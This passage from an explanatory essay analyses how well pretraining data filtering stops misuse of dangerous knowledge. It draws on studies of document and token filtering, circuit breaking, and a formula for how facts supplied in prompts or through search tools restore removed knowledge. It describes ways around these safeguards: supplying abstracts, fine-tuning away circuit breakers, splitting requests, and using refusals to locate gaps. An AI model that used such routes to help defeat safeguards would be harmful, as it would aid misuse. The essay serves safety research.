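O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether the filtered models could use the missing knowledge when it was in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 four-option questions based on abstracts of papers on the target subject. Each model answered a "closed-book" version with only the question and an "open-book" version with the abstract in the prompt.

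*Deep Ignorance*, an article for a wider audience by EleutherAI, which led the project, reports that the filtered models scored almost at chance on the closed-book version. On the open-book version, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. So the two sides of the formula from *UnUnlearning* were close, at least for questions about a short text.

This is strong evidence that a filtered model can use information in the prompt that it never learned in training, but weaker evidence that it can combine a supplied fact with a stored one. Every abstract contained the answer, so a model could often succeed by finding the right phrase.

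Some questions may have required a model to combine the abstract with facts from its weights. The researchers intended the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, but they also asked Claude for questions that needed solid background knowledge. EleutherAI suggests that this need for both sources could explain why the filtered models did slightly worse than the unfiltered one, which could draw on the abstract and its own knowledge of the subject.

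The filter was much better at resisting fine-tuning. After 10,000 steps of training on about 305 million tokens from the target subject, the filtered models still knew less about it than the unfiltered model. But a model needed only one abstract to answer an open-book question. An attacker can therefore get around the filter with much less effort by supplying an abstract than by fine-tuning, though the abstract restores only the facts it contains, while fine-tuning can restore knowledge of a whole subject.

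A second safeguard, circuit breaking, did stop the models from using the abstracts. It is a form of fine-tuning that disrupts a model's internal numbers when the model processes harmful material, whether from its weights or from the prompt. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering the questions even when the prompt contained the answer.

This protection lasted only as long as nobody changed the weights. Circuit breaking alone quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned a model on ordinary Wikipedia text. No combination of safeguards worked when they fine-tuned a model on the target subject and then put the abstract in its prompt. A company that keeps its weights private can prevent this kind of attack, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it.

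### Filtering individual tokens

Filtering out whole documents can miss a fact that appears in a document about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, describe an early example. GPT-2 was trained on English documents, but a few of them contained short French phrases, and researchers could still get some basic French out of the model. A link could likewise survive a filter as one sentence in an otherwise harmless article.

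Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of related subjects such as biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared two ways of handling medical tokens. In "loss masking", the token stays in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict it. In "removal", a placeholder replaces the token in the input.

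Loss masking could let a model infer more than removal would, because the model still reads the medical words as context for the words that follow. Removal hides them completely but makes the surrounding text less coherent.

For the largest models, removal was far more effective than filtering whole documents. With removal, the model predicted medical text about as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with 1/30 for document filtering. Models trained with removal also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with only a slight loss in biology and no noticeable loss in subjects further from medicine.

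One of the exams, from the US medical licensing system, uses clinical questions that typically describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or treatment. These questions are close to the mixed condition, because the prompt supplies the facts about the patient and the model has to know the medicine. The filtered models' failure on this exam shows how a link filter should work when nobody supplies the missing link.

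The researchers also asked the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the replies. Token filtering made the answers roughly 10 to 20 times less correct. The filtered models could repeat medical words from a question, but they almost always used them wrongly. For example, one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

These tests didn't supply a medical text, so they don't show how much a textbook page would have helped. But they suggest a broad filter could make a supplied fact harder to use. A model that has never learned what a cyst is may not be able to interpret a sentence about treating one. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were larger and had kept most of their general knowledge, which probably helped them interpret the abstracts.

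A narrow filter preserves the knowledge that harmless tasks need, but it also preserves the other facts needed for a harmful chain of reasoning. Broadening the filter protects better against misuse because it leaves the model with less knowledge to combine with a fact supplied in the prompt, but it also makes the model worse at more of its legitimate work.

### Estimating the protection

A simple formula shows how these considerations fit together:

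**success = s × c + (1 − s) × g**

Here *s* is the chance that the missing fact reaches the prompt, *c* is the model's chance of success when it does, and *g* is its chance of success when it doesn't. The first term covers attempts in which someone or something supplies the fact, and the second covers those in which the model has to guess or find another way.

Suppose the model succeeds 90% of the time with the missing fact and 5% of the time without it. These numbers are invented. If the fact reaches the prompt in one attempt out of ten, the overall chance of success is

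**0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135**

If it reaches the prompt in nine attempts out of ten, the chance is

**0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.815**

The same filtered model therefore succeeds 13.5% of the time in one setting and 81.5% in the other. If an unfiltered model would succeed 90% of the time, the filter prevents 85% of those successes in the first setting and only about 9% in the second.

The formula also applies to a conclusion filter, where the missing fact is the conclusion and *g* is the chance that the model rebuilds it from the two links it still knows. If the model can reason in writing, *g* could be high. The table assumes 80%.

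| Chance that the missing fact reaches the prompt | Success with a link filter (g = 5%) | Success with a conclusion filter (g = 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5% | 81% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 85% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 89% |

With the conclusion filter, keeping the missing statement out of the prompt makes little difference, because the model rarely needs it. With the link filter, each increase of 10 percentage points in *s* raises the chance of success by 8.5 points. Blocking documents and search results therefore helps most when the filter has removed a link that the model cannot infer.

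*Deep Ignorance* measured the two ends of this range, setting *s* to 0 in the closed-book version and 1 in the open-book version. Neither version measures how often a real user would find the right abstract. The closed-book scores also overstate *g* for practical tasks, because a model can be right 25% of the time by guessing among four options, which it wouldn't have when producing a working method.

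### How the missing fact might reach the prompt

A user may not know which fact the model lacks. This is an obstacle because someone who needs help with a subject often can't identify the gap in an explanation. In the Django example, the user would have to realize that the missing fact is the language's creator, not the language itself.

The model's reply may reveal which fact is missing. When GPT-NeoX and the models in EchoQA failed to combine a supplied fact with a stored one, they often wrote that some information was missing. If a model replies that the creator of Python is unknown, the user knows exactly what to look up. Shumailov and colleagues note a similar risk with refusals, since a refusal can show a malicious user which information is worth finding.

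But a filtered model's answers won't always show that a fact is missing. Some of the medical answers that Rathi and Radford collected were coherent but completely false. A user without medical knowledge might have accepted them instead of looking for the missing fact.

A search tool reduces the need for the user to know what is missing. Suppose the user supplies the fact 10% of the time, and a search tool finds it in 80% of the attempts, whether or not the user does. The chance that the fact reaches the prompt by at least one route is

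**s = 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82**

With the earlier values of *c* and *g*, the chance of success rises from 13.5% to about 75%. The filter and the user are the same, and most of the increase comes from the search tool.

A single search often won't work this well. Banerjee and colleagues found that searching with a question's own words ranked the necessary evidence poorly when the question didn't name the bridge entity. A search for "Django" might return many pages about websites and none about Python's creator. But a model that can reason and search repeatedly could recall Python first and then search for it by name, which is much easier.

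Models recall frequently repeated facts best, and those are usually the easiest to find online. A filter can keep such a fact out of the weights, but a search tool may quickly return it. A rare fact is harder to find, but the model might not have learned it even without a filter. Filtering should therefore help most when a fact is common in the training data but hard for users to find, or when the model has no search tool and its users have few relevant documents.

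### Inferring the missing link

A model might also work out the missing link from its general knowledge. When O'Brien announced *Deep Ignorance* on an online forum, a reader objected that a model could reconstruct a dangerous method from a description of its purpose, general science, and passing mentions in news and fiction. Preventing this would require removing basic science or weakening the model's ability to reason, and either would make the model much less useful.

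This would raise *g*, the chance of success when nobody supplies the fact. With *s* at 10%, raising *g* from 5% to 40% increases the overall chance of success from 13.5% to 45%. Controlling what enters the prompt doesn't reduce this part of the risk.

The near-chance closed-book results are evidence that the models in *Deep Ignorance* didn't reconstruct much. But these were weak models without instruction training, and scoring them by the probability of each answer gave them no opportunity to reason in writing. A large model that can reason for several pages would be a much harder test. The forum reader doubted that language models of the time could reconstruct facts this way, but expected the protection to fail if later models reasoned better.

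This objection still applies even though Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew. They measured effectiveness by comparing filtered and unfiltered models of the same size, mainly on how well they predicted medical text. A larger filtered model could fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart on that measure and still be better than a smaller one at inferring a particular missing link. Their largest model also had only 1.8 billion parameters, so the trend is weak evidence about models that can carry out long chains of reasoning.

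Some facts are harder to infer than others. A model can't work out the name of Python's creator by reasoning about Python, because the name is arbitrary, but it may be able to derive a removed physical relationship from principles it still knows. A developer choosing which link to remove should therefore prefer one that the rest of the model's knowledge doesn't imply, as long as removing it wouldn't damage too many harmless uses.

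### Wrong facts and long tasks

A fact supplied in the prompt may be wrong. EleutherAI compares the open-book test to a search system with perfect retrieval, because the prompt contained the relevant abstract and no misleading or conflicting text. Real search results are less reliable, and people sometimes publish false information about dangerous subjects.

Errors in the supplied fact lower *c*. If the fact is correct 70% of the time and a wrong fact always leads to failure, *c* falls from 90% to 63%. With *s* at 90%, the overall chance of success falls from 81.5% to about 57%, which is still far higher than it would be without any supplied fact.

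A filtered model may also be worse at detecting an error in the text it is given, because it has no stored version of the fact to compare with the text. An unfiltered model might not do much better, since recent models often follow a plausible passage that contradicts the facts stored in their weights, but it wouldn't have needed the passage. Wrong information is therefore a more serious problem for someone using the filtered model, unless that person can compare several sources or test the result and try again.

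Another objection is that two-hop trivia questions are unlike long practical tasks. Naming the creator of a programming language requires one missing fact and a short answer, while a harmful project may take weeks and require equipment, physical skill and many correct decisions. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that WMDP-Bio measures factual knowledge and doesn't directly test whether a model can assist with a biological attack, which may require skills such as interpreting images and using tools.

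This is a good reason not to read the percentages as chances of a successful attack, but it doesn't necessarily make the filter more protective. Suppose a task is so difficult that an unfiltered model succeeds only 30% of the time. A filtered model also succeeds 30% of the time when the missing fact is in the prompt, but 1% of the time when it isn't. If the fact is in the prompt in nine of ten attempts, the filtered model succeeds in about 27% of attempts. The filter still prevents only about a tenth of the successes, even though the task is much harder than before.

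The comparison changes if the task needs several missing facts. Suppose it needs five, and each has a 90% chance of reaching the prompt independently of the others. All five reach it only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). With *c* at 90% and *g* at 5%, the chance of success falls from 81.5% with one missing fact to about 55% with five. If each fact has only a 50% chance, all five reach the prompt 3% of the time, and the chance of success is less than 8%.

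The assumption of independence matters a great deal because one document might contain all five facts. A filter that removes many links gives the most protection on a long task when the facts are scattered across sources that are hard to find. Some practical knowledge may not appear in any document, but the unfiltered model would lack it too, so filtering would not be the reason for its absence.

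### What the model adds to the document

O'Brien and colleagues instead reply to the search problem by arguing that if a model can find dangerous information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool directly, so the model may provide little additional help.

This is convincing for a question whose answer is in the document. The researchers designed their open-book questions to be trivial for someone without expertise who had the abstract, so a person who already had it would hardly need the model. Success on those questions shows that filtering left the models able to use the text, but it doesn't show that the models would give an attacker much extra help.

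The reply is weaker when the document contains only one of the two facts and the model stores the other. Suppose a person whose document contains the answer succeeds 85% of the time alone and 90% with the model, a gain of 5 percentage points. If the document instead leaves out a step that needs expert knowledge, the same person might succeed 20% of the time alone and 90% with the model, a gain of 70 points. These figures are invented, but they show why a test with the answer in the text can understate the danger of combining a supplied fact with stored knowledge.

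The protection also depends on which hop the filter removed. If it removed the second hop, the fact the user supplies already contains the answer, and the user may only need help recognizing that it is relevant. If it removed the first hop, the model still has to provide the answer from its weights, so it usually adds more to what the user knows. A developer who can remove only one hop may therefore get more protection by removing the second, provided both are equally hard to find and remove.

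The model may also save time in the search itself by choosing better search terms or reading hundreds of documents. It can still do this when the filter has removed the whole subject from its weights.

### Controlling what enters the prompt

Since a supplied fact can undo much of a filter's effect, Shumailov and colleagues argue that developers also need to check what users send to a model and what it returns. These checks aim to lower *s* by blocking the missing fact, or *c* by blocking the answer that uses it. They are limited because the same text can be harmless in one context and harmful in another, and because a user can split a harmful request into pieces that look harmless separately.

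Token filtering may make refusals easier to train. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused about twice as many new medical questions as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary ones. It did this without knowing much medicine, perhaps because it only had to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar text. The test didn't include a document that supplied the missing knowledge. Such a document might make an unfamiliar question look more familiar.

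A model's tendency to ignore stored facts when the prompt includes a text could also lower *c*, but a developer shouldn't rely on this. In EchoQA, adding one sentence to the prompt greatly reduced this tendency in some models, and a user can add such a sentence too.

Developers could also deliberately restore removed knowledge through the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could remove sensitive material from a model's weights and keep it in a separate database, which the model could search only when helping trusted users. A vaccine researcher could then get help that other users could not. This would work only while the company controlled access to the model and the database and untrusted users couldn't find the same material elsewhere.

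O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite papers from the target subject with incorrect details, and mixed the rewritten papers into the final stage of training. They found no convincing evidence that this worked better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the target subject. They suspect that the rewritten papers made the models more familiar with biological language and better at exploiting clues in the tests.

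Researchers could estimate all three quantities in the formula with a harmless version of the problem. They could train one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with every statement of who created certain programming languages removed. They could measure *g* by asking two-hop questions without any documents, and *c* by adding the missing creator to the prompt, among decoys. They could measure *s* for a given search tool by letting the model use it and counting how often the creator's name reached the prompt. Running each test with and without a chain of thought would show how much of the protection depends on the model having to answer immediately.
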